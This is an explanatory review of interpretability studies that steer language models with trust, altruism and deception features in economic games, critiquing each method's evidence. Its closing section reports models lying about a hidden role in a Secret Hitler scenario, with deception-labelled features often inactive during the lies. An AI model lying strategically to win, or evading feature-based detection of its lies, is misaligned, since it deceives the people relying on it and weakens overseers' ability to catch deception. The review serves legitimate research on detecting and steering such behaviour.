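Trust matters more when the game is repeated. Suppose the partner cooperates until the player first defects, and then defects forever. After each round, the game continues with probability q. A player who always cooperates earns an average total of 5/(1 − q) dollars. A player who always defects earns $7 once and then $3 a round, for an average total of 7 + 3q/(1 − q) dollars. Always cooperating earns at least as much when q is one half or more, but only a player who trusts the partner to keep cooperating can count on this.

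In preliminary tests with Mixtral, a larger open model, the prompt mentioned a human partner waiting in the next room and an unknown number of rounds. The shorter prompt for Gemma and LLaMA3, an open model from Meta, has neither detail. It sets out the payoffs, states the goal of earning as much money as possible, and lists what happened in earlier rounds, without using the word "trust".

### Measuring what a feature does

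Each prompt included three finished rounds. A round can end in four ways, so there are 4³ = 64 possible histories. The prompt stopped just before the colour of the model's next choice, and the researcher recorded the probability that the next token would be "blue". The defection rate is the average of this probability over all 64 histories. The models wrote no reasoning before choosing, so each decision depended only on which of the two colour words was more likely to come next. In one unsteered example, Gemma-2B gave "green" a probability of 56% and "blue" 43%.

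Gemma-2B's dictionary had 16,384 features. The researcher kept the 2,339 that were active on the prompt, about 14% of the total, and compared their effects using a measure called δ. This is the difference between the defection rate when steering adds the feature and the rate when steering subtracts it:

δ = P(blue | +w) − P(blue | −w)

Both probabilities are averages over the 64 histories. The trust feature, number 7445, would have failed the screen because it was not active on the prompt. The researcher seems to have tested it anyway because trust ought to matter in this game.

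The appendix shows that the best-known results come from three different models, each with its own autoencoder:

| Feature | Model | Defection rate, feature added | Defection rate, feature subtracted | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Gemma-2B | 23% | 95% | 72 points |
| Blue | Gemma-2B | 80% | 4% | 76 points |
| Sacrifice | Gemma-2B | 22% | 69% | 47 points |
| Change | Gemma-2B | 47% | 84% | 37 points |
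| Trust | Gemma-2B | 47% | 50% | 3 points |
| Environment | Gemma 2 2B | 34% | 84% | 50 points |
| Environment | LLaMA3 8B | 42% | 95% | 53 points |
| Blue | LLaMA3 8B | 81% | 27% | 54 points |
| Good faith/bad faith | LLaMA3 8B | 47% | 75% | 28 points |

The green and blue features are controls. Turning up a feature for the word "green" makes the model more likely to write "green", as expected. This confirms that the steering works, so the small effect of the trust feature is not simply due to a fault in the method.

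Trust and sacrifice can be compared fairly because both features belong to Gemma-2B. Comparing trust with good faith is much less informative, because the good faith feature belongs to LLaMA3, which differs from Gemma-2B in size and training and might have a trust feature that works well.

### What the trust result means

If the feature responds to the word "trust" or to talk about trust, we would expect it to be inactive here, because the prompt contains neither. Its inactivity is weaker evidence against the feature representing situations that call for trust, because the short prompt doesn't mention future rounds, and in a single round trust gives a player no financial reason to cooperate. The example of the stranger and the house keys would be a better test.

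The steering result is separate evidence, because adding a feature's direction can change the output even if the feature was inactive. The 3-point gap suggests that feature 7445 does not control whether Gemma-2B cooperates.

However, δ can miss some effects. If adding and subtracting a feature both made the model more cooperative, the two changes would cancel out. Averaging over histories can also hide an effect, since more trust might make the model kinder to partners who had cooperated and harsher to those who had betrayed it. But the researcher writes that the probabilities barely changed, so a large hidden effect seems unlikely.

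Gemma-2B has at least one other trust feature, number 7055 at layer 6, which Neuronpedia labels "the word 'trust' in various contexts and related phrases". It promotes "TRUST" and "Trust", but also "bandung", "marseille" and "chèvre", which are hard to reconcile with a clean concept of trust. Repeating the experiment requires the model and layer as well as the feature number, because the same number can refer to different features in different dictionaries. For example, in a dictionary for layer 12 of the chat version of Gemma-2B, Neuronpedia's label for number 7445 is about product launches.

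### The good faith feature

The study's headline result is that steering with the good faith feature lowers LLaMA3's defection rate by 28 percentage points, from 75% with the feature subtracted to 47% with it added. Without steering, LLaMA3 defected about 70% of the time, so adding the feature lowered defection by about 23 points and subtracting it raised defection by about 5. The 23-point drop is the relevant figure for someone who wants a more cooperative agent, because they would start from the unsteered model.

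A more serious problem is that the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect. The abstract and main text say the feature lowers defection, but the appendix reverses the two rates, both in its table and in its list of notable features. In the appendix, adding the feature raises LLaMA3's defection rate to 75%, and subtracting it lowers the rate to 47%. The table also swaps the two rates for trust, though this hardly matters there. Swapped column headings alone can't explain the discrepancy, because the green and blue controls in the same table show the effect in the right direction.

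The feature's name doesn't help decide between the two versions. The researcher describes it as a feature for good faith and bad faith, in religious and business settings. A feature active on both phrases could represent the topic of honest dealing rather than a preference for honesty, so there is no obvious reason turning it up should make the model cooperate.

Neuronpedia's page for the feature suggests an even narrower reading. The tokens it promotes most include "taste", "standing", "faith", "conscience" and "stead", while the ones it suppresses most are mainly forms of "good". All the promoted words can follow "good" in a set phrase, as in "good taste", "in good standing" or "in good stead". The feature may therefore help the model finish such phrases after the word "good". This is a guess based only on the feature's effect on output tokens, but it fits the list better than a concept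 of honest negotiation does.

The researcher suggests that LLaMA3 associates one colour with good faith and the other with bad faith. This could be true, but the steering result alone doesn't establish it, because a feature for finishing phrases could also happen to make one colour more likely.

### Green, the environment and sacrifice

Features for the environment had larger effects than the good faith feature in both Gemma 2 and LLaMA3. The researcher counts the environment among the unexpected concepts the models share. But a simple explanation is that green is the colour of environmentalism, so turning up a feature for the environment would make the word "green" more likely in many kinds of text, whether or not the model was representing cooperation.

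The same problem could affect the sacrifice feature. Adding it lowered the defection rate to 22%, almost the same as the 23% from adding the feature for "green". The sacrifice feature is active on words about sacrifice, hope and victims, and on sentences opposing violence, so it may make the model more generous to its partner, or it may only make the model more likely to choose one colour.

A small change in the model's raw scores can have a large effect on its choice. In the unsteered Gemma-2B example, the scores for the next token were 24.22 for "green" and 23.95 for "blue", and the probability of each word depends on the difference between them. If steering raised green's lead by one point, from 0.27 to 1.27, the probability of "blue" would drop from 43% to about 22%. That would be enough to match the average effect of adding the sacrifice feature.

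Swapping the colours would separate the two explanations. If blue were the cooperative project, a feature for cooperation should make "blue" more likely, while a feature connected with the word "green" would still favour "green" and so increase defection. Replacing the colours with arbitrary letters would also help, as long as the experimenter swapped the letters between the two projects.

### Choosing the best of thousands of features

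The large effects are also easier to find among thousands of features. Most features change the scores for "green" and "blue" by slightly different amounts, so each has some effect on the defection rate. A researcher who searches all of them and reports the largest effects will have some impressive numbers even if none of the features is related to cooperation.

Suppose the gaps for 2,339 unrelated directions followed a bell curve centered on zero. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the largest gap toward cooperation would be about 35 points. With a standard deviation of 15, it would be about 52, which is more than the sacrifice feature's 47. These standard deviations are invented, but steering with random directions of the same length would measure the actual spread.

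A feature chosen for its large effect on one prompt might not have a similar effect on another. This differs from ordinary sampling error because the researcher calculated the probabilities directly from the model, so running the same prompts again would give the same answers. It would be fairly easy to check by choosing features on one version of the game and testing them on another with different payoffs, colours and wording.

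The trust feature is less exposed to this problem because the researcher appears to have chosen it for its meaning rather than its effect. The disappointing result for trust is therefore more believable than some of the exciting results for other features.

The preliminary tests with Mixtral also show how unstable a model's play can be. Against a partner who always cooperated, Mixtral defected either about 20% or about 80% of the time, even though the prompt and the partner's moves were identical. The only difference was a small amount of randomness in how the model picked its tokens, which in some games moved the defection rate from 10% to 90%. Since such a small random change can alter a whole game, a large effect from steering doesn't necessarily mean that a feature is important to the model's reasoning about its partner.

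The effects also varied with the history and the steering strength. Adding the "change" feature made Gemma-2B more cooperative on average, but not after every history. By contrast, the good faith feature changed LLaMA3's defection probability almost monotonically with steering strength for each of the 64 histories, which the researcher lists as one of the feature's advantages.

A steady response is useful for someone who wants to control a model. If instead a strength of 5 lowered defection and a strength of 10 raised it again, the measured effect of the feature would depend on which strength the experimenter used. But a steady response doesn't show what the feature means, because a feature that only made the word "green" more likely could produce the same kind of curve.

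### Does a second peak mean a single meaning?

The researcher also prefers the good faith feature because it looks monosemantic. Steering with a feature that has several meanings could introduce an unwanted concept, and people might not notice until the agent does something harmful. This worry is reasonable, but acting on it requires a way to recognise features with a single meaning.

The study's main evidence is a histogram of how often each feature is active at each strength, along with the feature's top-activating examples. If the histogram has a second peak at high strengths, the researcher takes this as a sign that the feature has one meaning. If the counts only fall as the strength rises, the feature probably has several meanings. By this test, the trust feature is monosemantic and the sacrifice feature is polysemantic.

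A second peak shows that some tokens activate the feature much more strongly than the rest, but those tokens needn't share a meaning. For example, a feature that is strongly active on both "good faith" and "good taste" could have a second peak just as easily as one that is active only on "good faith".

The test probably also favours features for words over features for abstract concepts. A text either contains the word "trust" or it doesn't, so a feature that detects the word will tend to be either strongly active or inactive. Situations call for different degrees of trust, from lending someone a pen to letting them look after a child. A feature whose activation rose with the degree of trust might have a smoothly falling histogram, and the test would then classify it as polysemantic even though it had a single meaning.

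The histogram for feature 7445 is compatible with its other results, because a monosemantic feature isn't necessarily relevant to a decision. Feature 7445 may well have a single meaning, possibly the word "trust".

The study ends with the hypothesis that steering with the good faith feature could also work outside the game, including for agents on people's devices and in robots. This is a large extrapolation, given the conflicting signs and the possible effect of the colours. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* argues more broadly that toy games with current models cannot provide robust evidence about how advanced agents will behave in the real world. It recommends studying specific properties of agents, both alone and in their dealings with others, and then working out how these properties affect the outcome.

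*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that earlier researchers rarely checked whether the features they found were accurate, reliable or useful for changing a model's behaviour. The paper uses sparse autoencoders to study how models change while learning to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in ordinary language. Diplomacy is a much richer setting for a trust feature than a choice between two colours.

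### Trust and deception features in a defecting agent

Kapros, Kapros and Moodley (2025) got a very different result from the same game in *Feature-Based Analysis of Safety-Relevant Multi-Agent Behavior*, a project that began at a hackathon. They had two agents based on Llama 3.3 70B play up to 50 rounds, then used Ember, a service from the interpretability company Goodfire, to see which features from a layer 50 autoencoder were active on the full record of the game.

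The first comparison was between an agent instructed to always cooperate and one instructed to always defect. Features connected with deception, manipulation and similar concerns scored low for the cooperating agent. For the defecting agent, a feature labelled "Trust and trustworthiness in relationships" scored 201, and one labelled "People falling for deception or trickery" scored 838.

A trust feature that is active while an agent keeps betraying its partner clearly isn't tracking the agent's trusting behaviour. It could be tracking the situation or the model's estimate of the other player, or it could be responding to the agent's own remarks about trust. The game record had a field for the reason behind each move, and an agent that always defects could easily mention trust or betrayal there.

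The scores are hard to interpret. Goodfire's *Accessing Features* explains that Ember's default score is the number of tokens on which a feature is active. Kapros and colleagues say they counted active tokens during the hackathon and later switched to averages. A score of 838 therefore means that the deception feature was active on many tokens, but it doesn't show how strongly.

A count also grows with the length of the text. A feature that is active on 5% of tokens will score 50 on a record of 1,000 tokens and 250 on one of 5,000. An agent that wrote longer explanations could get higher scores for many features without representing anything differently. Over a full 50 rounds, a score of 201 would mean the feature was active on only about four tokens per round.

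Kapros and colleagues later repeated the work with averages, more strategies and statistical tests. The strategies included copying the other player's previous move, choosing at random, and cooperating until the other player defects. The researchers found that features related to deception were active under almost every strategy. They describe this as agents systematically developing internal representations of deception, but say they don't know the cause.

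The prompt is a likely reason the trust feature stayed silent. The earlier study used investment projects, while this one used the traditional story of two suspects in separate interrogation rooms. The model has to imagine being a human arrested for a serious crime, with fears and doubts about what the other suspect will do. Each suspect serves one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves ten years. A model can hardly read this story without representing crime, suspicion and betrayal, and the story is the same whatever strategy the model has.

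Switching from counts to averages corrects for length, but every strategy's score still includes the activity that comes from the story. To find out what a strategy adds, one would have to subtract the score for the same prompt with no strategy and no history.

The story also mixes up honesty toward the other suspect with honesty toward the prosecutor. Staying silent counts as cooperation because it helps the other suspect, but it also hides something from the prosecutor. Confessing counts as defection, although it may mean telling the prosecutor the truth. A deception feature could therefore be active when an agent cooperates, because the agent is hiding a crime, and when it defects, because it is betraying a partner. With such a prompt, it would be more surprising if deception features were active under only one strategy.

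Changing the story may change the agents' choices as well as their features. MoralSim, a test described in EuroSafe AI's *Research Line*, had nine leading models play the Prisoner's Dilemma and a related game about contributing to a shared fund. The moral framing and the opponent's behaviour both significantly affected the models' choices, and no model behaved morally throughout. Anyone running a neutral version of the game would therefore need to record the agents' moves as well as their features.

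The two Prisoner's Dilemma studies don't contradict each other, because they used different trust features in models of very different sizes. Their results are also consistent with trust features activating when the text discusses trust. The Gemma-2B feature was inactive on a short prompt with no trust vocabulary, while the Llama 3.3 feature was active on an emotional story followed by a long record that included the model's own explanations.

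To test this explanation, researchers could give Llama 3.3 the investment version of the game without any written reasons. They should measure the features at the token just before the agent chooses, because a score for the whole record mixes the decision with everything the agent has read. If the trust feature were active at that token, and more active after a partner had cooperated than after a betrayal, its activation would depend on more than vocabulary.

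## Generosity features in the Dictator Game, and what they do to trust

Searching by label turned up a trust feature that was inactive in the game it was supposed to influence. Researchers can instead start from behaviour by getting the model to act in two different ways, comparing its activations, and keeping the features that account for the difference. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to generosity in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Adjusting the resulting features changes how much money the model gives away and how much it entrusts to another player. It is much less certain that any of these features represents generosity or trust.

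### The Dictator Game

In the Dictator Game, one player gets a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to a stranger. The stranger has no say and cannot reward or punish the choice, so economists usually treat giving as evidence of altruism. People give away about 28% on average, according to a meta-study cited in *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025).

Zhang and colleagues asked the model to divide $100 and to answer with a single whole number. One prompt began "You are a generous decision maker" and the other "You are a selfish decision maker", but the prompts were otherwise identical. They averaged the amounts in the ten most likely next tokens, weighted by probability, rather than collecting a large sample of answers. For example, if the model gave "50" a probability of 80% and "40" and "0" 10% each, its average gift would be $44.

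The model gave 49.1% under the generous prompt, 46.4% under a neutral prompt with no adjective, and 22.1% under the selfish prompt. The word "generous" raised giving by only 2.7 points, while "selfish" lowered it by 24.3. About 90% of the contrast between the generous and selfish prompts comes from the selfish one, so features that account for this contrast could just as well be called selfishness features.

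An even split seems to be the default answer for language models. Einwiller and colleagues tested eight models with ten neutral wordings of the game, and most tended to split the money equally. But some were sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, was far more generous when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it called it "Bitcoin". Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, also found that most models favoured equal splits, but the models moved toward self-interest when the same decision was presented as a currency exchange. A model that gives away half may be following a convention about dividing money, with little concern for the recipient.

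### Scoring features against the contrast

The search starts from the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. At each layer, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the activation under the selfish prompt from the one under the generous prompt:

δ = h(generous) − h(selfish)

They then scored each feature by multiplying this difference by the feature's direction:

A = δ · d

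The score is positive when the feature's direction points the same way as the shift from selfish to generous, and negative when it points the opposite way.

Here is an invented example with activations of two numbers and three features.

| Feature | Direction | Strength, generous prompt | Strength, selfish prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Half" | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| "Zero" | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
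| Politeness | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding up the features gives an activation of (2.8, 0.6) for the generous prompt and (0.8, 1.6) for the selfish one, so δ is (2, −1). The "half" feature scores 2 × 1 + (−1) × 0 = 2. The politeness feature scores 2 × 0.8 + (−1) × 0.6 = 1, which ties it with "zero" for size, even though its strength was the same under both prompts. Its score is positive only because its direction overlaps with that of "half". The score can therefore be used to shortlist features, but a high score doesn't show that a feature had any effect.

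Feeding δ into the sparse autoencoder to see which features come out is misleading, as *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) explains. A difference between two activations is much shorter than an ordinary activation, so the encoder's fixed offsets have too much influence on the result. Subtraction also cancels components that nearly all activations share, and the encoder was trained only on activations that include them. Multiplying δ by the feature's direction avoids both problems because it doesn't use the encoder.

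To avoid relying on one wording, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight variations of the prompt pair. Three changed the sum to $20, $70 or $128. Others replaced "generous" with "prosocial" or "selfish" with "egoistic", or changed the description of the task, for example from "divide" to "allocate". They kept a feature only if it was active in at least one prompt of every pair and its score had the same sign each time. They then ranked the remaining features by the average size of their scores and selected the top 2,048.

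The 2,048 selected features are 0.024% of the roughly 8.4 million across the model's 32 layers. The selection was less strict than this percentage suggests, because few features are active on any one token. For example, if each layer had 128 active features at the last token, there would be 4,096 in total, and 2,048 would be half of them.

### Swapping features between prompts

A feature that differs between the prompts might still have no effect on the answer, so Zhang and colleagues tested for an effect with activation patching. They ran the generous prompt again but replaced the strengths of the chosen features with those recorded under the selfish prompt, leaving the text and the rest of the model unchanged.

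In the invented example, this means lowering "half" from 2 to 0 and raising "zero" from 0 to 1. The activation then becomes (0.8, 1.6), exactly what the selfish prompt produces. If the chosen features capture the whole difference, patching has to work, because the later layers receive the same numbers as they would under the selfish prompt. The experiment can show how few features are enough, and which ones.

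For this purpose the researchers sorted the features using a distinction from psychology between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). They took 90 questions that call for quick judgements, such as whether a line from a film review is positive, and 90 that need several steps, such as arithmetic word problems. Each feature got a score:

D = (S₂ − S₁) / (S₂ + S₁)

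S₁ and S₂ are the numbers of quick and multi-step questions on which the feature was active. A feature active on 10 quick questions and 30 multi-step ones would score 0.5. They excluded features that were rarely active on any of the six sets of questions and ranked the remaining 983 by D. The bottom third became the System 1 features and the top third became the System 2 features. These labels depend only on rank, so they would exist even if the features hardly differed.

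Patching selfish strengths into the generous run had these effects:

| Features patched | Drop in average giving, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All 2,048 | 18.6 |
| System 1 and System 2 together (655) | 18.8 |
| System 2 only (328) | 10.3 |
| System 1 only (327) | 1.0 |
| Random set of unclassified features (327) | 0.6 (0.5 in an earlier version of the paper) |

Patching the whole set closed about 69% of the 27-point gap between the two prompts. Patching in the other direction, from generous to selfish, gave qualitatively similar results.

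The System 1 features have a larger effect when the System 2 features are patched too than the small one the table shows for them alone. Patching both groups together lowers giving by 18.8 points, while their separate effects add up to 11.3. Once the System 2 features have been changed, changing the System 1 features as well therefore lowers giving by another 8.5 points. One possible reason is that later layers can attend to the word "generous" in the prompt and undo a change made in earlier layers.

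The larger effect of System 2 features may also come mostly from their position in later layers rather than from deliberation. These features are relatively more common in layers 21 to 26, while System 1 features are more common in layers 13 to 21. Arad and colleagues had already found that features with strong effects on the output tend to be in later layers. Zhang and colleagues describe the influence of the System 2 features as "more proximal", which fits this explanation. Comparing the two groups within a single layer would show whether the type of feature matters as well as its position.

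The random set is a useful control because its features had passed the same generosity screen as the others. Patching all 1,393 unclassified features produced only a small change, so at least two thirds of the features that the search picked out do very little when patched without the rest.

About 1,065 of the 1,393 features were unclassified because they were rarely active on the benchmark questions. A feature specific to generosity would probably be among them, since film reviews and arithmetic problems seldom involve it. But the unclassified features did very little, and nearly all of the effect comes from features that are often active on such unrelated questions. This suggests that the model's giving depends mostly on general-purpose features whose values change when the prompt mentions selfishness.

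### Names taken from promoted tokens

Zhang and colleagues also described the features by the tokens they promote, using the same calculation as Neuronpedia. They compared each feature's top ten tokens with a handmade list of words and assigned the feature a category if at least one token matched.

| Category | Some of the words on the list | Example of a feature and its promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|
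| Self-interested strategy | zero, 0, nothing, keep, all, tiny | Layer 30, no. 55090: "0", "zero" |
| Fairness strategy | split, half, equal, 50, middle | Layer 22, no. 148976: "split", "50" |
| Negative sentiment | sorry, refuse, guilt, sad | Layer 26, no. 199504: "sorry", "apologies" |
| Positive sentiment | happy, good, thanks, joy | Layer 20, no. 66169: "fun", "happiness" |

Patching the strategy features changed the model's giving substantially, while patching the sentiment features had almost no effect. This may not show that the model's giving depends on strategy and not on sentiment, because "0" and "50" are also two of the most likely answers in the game. A feature that promotes "50" may change the model's giving without having anything to do with fairness, just as the features for "green" and "blue" changed a model's choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

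The categories are loose in other ways. A layer 19 feature that promotes "bottom", "worse" and "worst" counts as self-interested because "bottom" is on the list. A layer 24 feature that promotes "middle" and "central" counts as fairness, though it could equally be about geography. A feature that matches both a strategy and a sentiment is classified by the strategy.

Zhang and colleagues call the System 1 and System 2 labels "operational", meaning that each label stands only for a pattern of activity on the benchmarks. They say their interpretations describe patterns in the model and are not evidence of human-like thinking. They did not trace how the features combine to produce an answer, and they don't know where in training the features come from.

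None of the features in their examples is a plausible "altruism feature", and a researcher who searched by label would have picked something quite different. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, searched by label in the larger Llama 3.3 70B and chose feature 31935, labelled "Altruistic and selfless behavior or intentions". They used it in the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Without steering, this feature was not among the ten most active while the model decided whether to accept an offer; the most active features had labels about economic tradeoffs, game theory and the language of negotiation. Turning up feature 31935 put it at the top of the list, but this only confirms that the steering happened.

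### From giving to trusting

To steer the model, Zhang and colleagues combined the features into one vector at each layer:

f = α Σ Δfᵢ dᵢ

Δfᵢ is feature i's strength under the generous prompt minus its strength under the selfish one, and α is the steering strength. Unlike the score δ · d, this formula leaves out any feature whose strength didn't change, such as the politeness feature in the invented example. Under the neutral Dictator Game prompt, positive steering concentrated the model's answers on $50 and negative steering moved them toward zero.

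They then used the same vector in the Trust Game, with the model as the sender, starting with $100. The unsteered model sent 16.4% of the money, compared with 43.2% at α = 1 and 2.8% at α = −1. This change is far larger than the one the trust feature in Gemma-2B produced in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although the features used here were selected without reference to trust.

Without steering, the model gave away 46.4% in the Dictator Game but sent only 16.4% in the Trust Game. This is odd, because a sender who cares about the other player should send at least as much in the Trust Game, where each dollar is worth three to the recipient and some of the money may come back. The wording of the prompts may explain the difference. The Dictator prompt asks the model to "divide" $100, which invites an even split, while the Trust prompt asks how much to "send". Positive steering brought the Trust Game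 figure close to the Dictator Game figure, so it may simply have made the model treat the Trust Game as another sum to divide.

Even if the steered model was more prosocial, it may not have been more trusting. Zhang and colleagues also ran a Dictator Game in which each dollar given was worth four to the recipient, who could return nothing. Positive steering increased giving there too, although no trust was involved. To isolate trust, one would have to subtract this kind of increase. For example, if giving rose by 20 points in a version of the Trust Game without returns, only 6.8 of the 26.8 points could be attributed to trust. The researchers also didn't ask the steered model what share it expected to get back, so they can't rule out that steering changed this expectation.

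The results from the Ultimatum Game fit altruism less well. Under positive steering, the model offered more when it made the offer, but it also raised the minimum it would accept when it received one. A more altruistic responder should accept less, since rejecting an offer costs the other player money. Fan and colleagues define an altruistic responder as one who accepts low offers, and a prompt describing an altruistic persona got their model to accept as little as 10 tokens out of 100. A rising minimum looks more like a demand for equal shares, or a preference for answers near 50.

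Steering also affected two tasks with no other player. In one, the model divided $100 between a safe asset and a risky one that paid double or nothing with equal probability. In the other, it chose how much of the money to take today and how much to invest at a 10% return over a year. Zhang and colleagues connect these effects to evidence that people's social, risk and time preferences are correlated. That may be right, but neither task gives the model anyone to be generous to. The effect on the risky asset in particular makes the Trust Game result harder to interpret, because sending money to a stranger is also a gamble.

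The researchers checked whether their vector merely changes numbers. They used three puzzles whose correct answers are 1, 5 and 7, including one about a bat and a ball that cost $12 together, where the bat costs $10 more than the ball. Steering hardly affected the answers. This rules out a crude effect that raises or lowers every number, but the test is fairly easy to pass, because a slight push toward "50" is unlikely to displace an answer to which the model assigns high probability. A small push can matter much more for an allocation, which has no correct answer.

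A stricter placebo would ask the model to divide 100 grams of flour between two bowls. If positive steering favours an even split and negative steering leaves one bowl nearly empty, the vector is about dividing things in general, and we would not need a social explanation for its effect on trust.

### Would the plain difference do as well?

In the invented example, the steering vector at α = 1 is 2 × (1, 0) − 1 × (0, 1) = (2, −1), which is δ, the difference the search began with. Splitting δ into features and adding them back together gives the same vector, and the only gain is that two of the parts now have names.

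With a real model, the sum of features doesn't exactly match δ, because the sparse autoencoder doesn't capture everything in the activation and the screen removes some features. The screen could be useful, since the features it removes matter only for a budget of $100 or for one particular adjective. But the closer the sum gets to δ, the better it explains the difference between the prompts, and the less reason there is to steer with it instead of δ, which is already available.

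Ji Ma used plain differences, without a sparse autoencoder, to steer Dictator Game choices in the same Llama model in *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation* (2026). Ma extracted vectors for variables in the prompt, such as the change from a male to a female persona, and removed the overlap between them so that each vector represented one variable. For example, subtracting the part of the vector (3, 1) that lies along the direction (0, 1) leaves (3, 0).

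The same step could settle part of the dispute about Zhang and colleagues' vector. A researcher could remove from it the directions that promote "0", "50" and "half" and steer with what remains. If the model still sent more money in the Trust Game, the vector would have to contain more than a preference for particular answers.

The fairest comparison would be to steer with δ itself, scaled to the same length, in the same games. Simple methods have often matched or beaten sparse autoencoders at steering, so it wouldn't be surprising if δ matched or beat the features here. The features would still be useful for understanding δ, since one can't patch its "System 2 part" without first splitting δ up.

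Even if we understand the vector, we haven't found a feature for altruism, because Zhang and colleagues patched and steered with groups of hundreds of features. If the 655 classified features contributed equally to the effect, each would account for about 0.03 percentage points. Their contributions are surely unequal, and a few features may produce most of the effect, but finding them would require patching features one at a time or in small groups. Until somebody does this, we can infer very little from the group's effect about any one feature in it, and even less about a feature labelled "trust", which may not be in the group.

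### Obedience to a word

The steering vector represents how the model's features change when the prompt contains "generous" instead of "selfish", so adding it under a neutral prompt is a bit like adding the word to the prompt. This would also explain why the vector works in several games, since a model told that it is selfish would presumably send less money in the Trust Game too. Running the Trust Game with the original one-word prompts and no steering would show how much of the change from 2.8% to 43.2% the words alone can produce.

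The eight variations do not rule this out, because a feature that tracks which character the model has to play would pass all of them. Each variation puts an adjective for the model's character in the same place and changes only the adjective, the sum of money or the description of the task.

Models can follow such instructions even when the resulting choice makes no sense. Fan and colleagues offered Llama 3.3 70B a choice between 50 guaranteed tokens and a coin flip for a prize that varied in size. A persona that was "barely" inclined to take risks had no effect. One that was "slightly" inclined made the model choose the coin flip when the prize was only 20 to 25 tokens, so even a win would have given it less than the safe option. A person with a slight taste for risk would not do this, so the model seems to have been responding to the word "risk" itself.

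Two further experiments would help distinguish obedience from generosity. The first would create the contrast without describing the model's character, for example by saying that the recipient has just lost their home or just won the lottery. If the same features accounted for the difference in giving, they wouldn't be tied to persona words. The second would switch the features off under the neutral prompt. If the model still gave 46.4%, the features would help it follow a persona but wouldn't produce its ordinary giving.

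Some evidence suggests that steering does more than imitate a persona. Cook and colleagues found that control vectors (another name for steering vectors) reliably moved models toward keeping more money, while persona prompts had a more limited effect. But their personas described demographic and social characteristics, which is much less direct than telling a model to be selfish.

### Persona vectors in games

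In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) looked for altruism in Qwen 2.5 7B without using a sparse autoencoder. They computed a persona vector, which is a direction for a character trait. Another model wrote 50 moral dilemmas about things like charity, volunteering and helping coworkers, and Qwen answered each one under five instructions that encouraged altruism and five that encouraged self-interest. A third model filtered out responses that didn't fit. To get the vector, Sun and Zhang subtracted the average activation for the remaining self-interested responses from the average for the altruistic ones.

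Without steering, Qwen gave an average of $15 of $100 in the Dictator Game. With the altruism vector added at a strength of 3, it gave as much as $55 on average. The vector came from dilemmas about everyday life, and the average exceeded an even split, so the increase is harder to dismiss as a preference for the answer "50" picked up from the game. The comparison with Zhang and colleagues is loose because the models and their default behaviour differ so much, but it shows that a vector computed as a plain average can have a large effect on giving.

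Negative steering worked much less well on Qwen. Down to a strength of −2, it made the model only slightly more self-interested, and beyond that the amounts Qwen offered went up again. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one direction. A simpler possibility is that each vector mainly contains whatever separates its prompts from the model's default. Qwen behaved much the same with self-interested instructions as with none, so its vector would contain a lot about altruism and little about selfishness. Llama's default was close to its generous prompt, so its vector would contain more about selfishness. That would explain why negative steering worked on Llama, but not why positive steering also had a large effect on it in the Trust Game.

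Sun and Zhang's experiments on forgiveness show the risk of judging a trust feature by what the model writes. They built a vector for forgiveness, described partly as a willingness to restore trust after someone has broken it, and used it in a Trust Game where the partner had previously returned nothing. As they increased the vector's strength, a judging model rated the responses as more forgiving, but Qwen sent less money. The steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence in small, careful steps and sent around $30. Without steering, it was more likely to sympathise with the partner's difficulties and discuss the possible gains from investing.

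The same thing happened to a lesser degree with altruism. In a game where the model had cost another player $100 and could choose how much to pay back, raising the strength from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism rating but increased the payment by only 50%. At strengths this high, the responses also became less coherent, and the model's stated reasons sometimes didn't match its decision.

Sun and Zhang also made separate vectors for what the model expects of others. They rewrote the games so that the model had to predict how much the other player would give. The vector for expected altruism changed these predictions more than the vector for the model's own altruism did, and in the intended direction, so the two are at least partly distinct. In the Trust Game, researchers can therefore steer the model's generosity and its expectations separately, and record both how much it sends and how much it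 expects back. These results come from one small model, and the model that rated the training responses also judged the games, so the separation needs testing elsewhere.

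## Deception features while a model is lying

It is hard to be certain whether a model trusts another player, but easier to tell whether it has lied about its role in a game, because the experimenter assigned the role. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used such lies to test features with "deception" in their labels. It put 38 models in a position where a lie would help them win, and every model lied at least once. In Gemma 2, most of the deception features examined there were inactive during the lies. In Llama 3.3 70B, steering with such features did not make the model honest.

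### The game

The game is based on Secret Hitler, a party game about hidden loyalties. Three of the five players are Liberals and two are Fascists, one of whom is the Fascist Leader. The Fascists win if the group elects the Leader president within ten rounds.

The model joins the game partway through the sixth round, after reading a made-up record of the play so far. In this record, the model is the Leader, three players have nominated it for president, and two players demand to know which party it belongs to. Under the rules, players may not lie in speeches, but nobody enforces this and the new president can pardon a lie. The model then writes its speech.

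The researchers ran between 2 and 30 trials per model, so "lied at least once" means different things for different models. A model that lies with probability p in each trial will lie at least once in n trials with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each independent trial, the chance that it happens at least once is 19% in 2 trials and 96% in 30. Grok 3 lied in 2 of 10 trials, while models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 lied in every trial.

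The prompt also tells the model to play "ruthlessly to win", and DeLeeuw and colleagues accept that this rules out any claim about spontaneous deception. People normally lie about their roles in these games, and a model that represents its speech as a bluff in a game might not represent it as betrayal.

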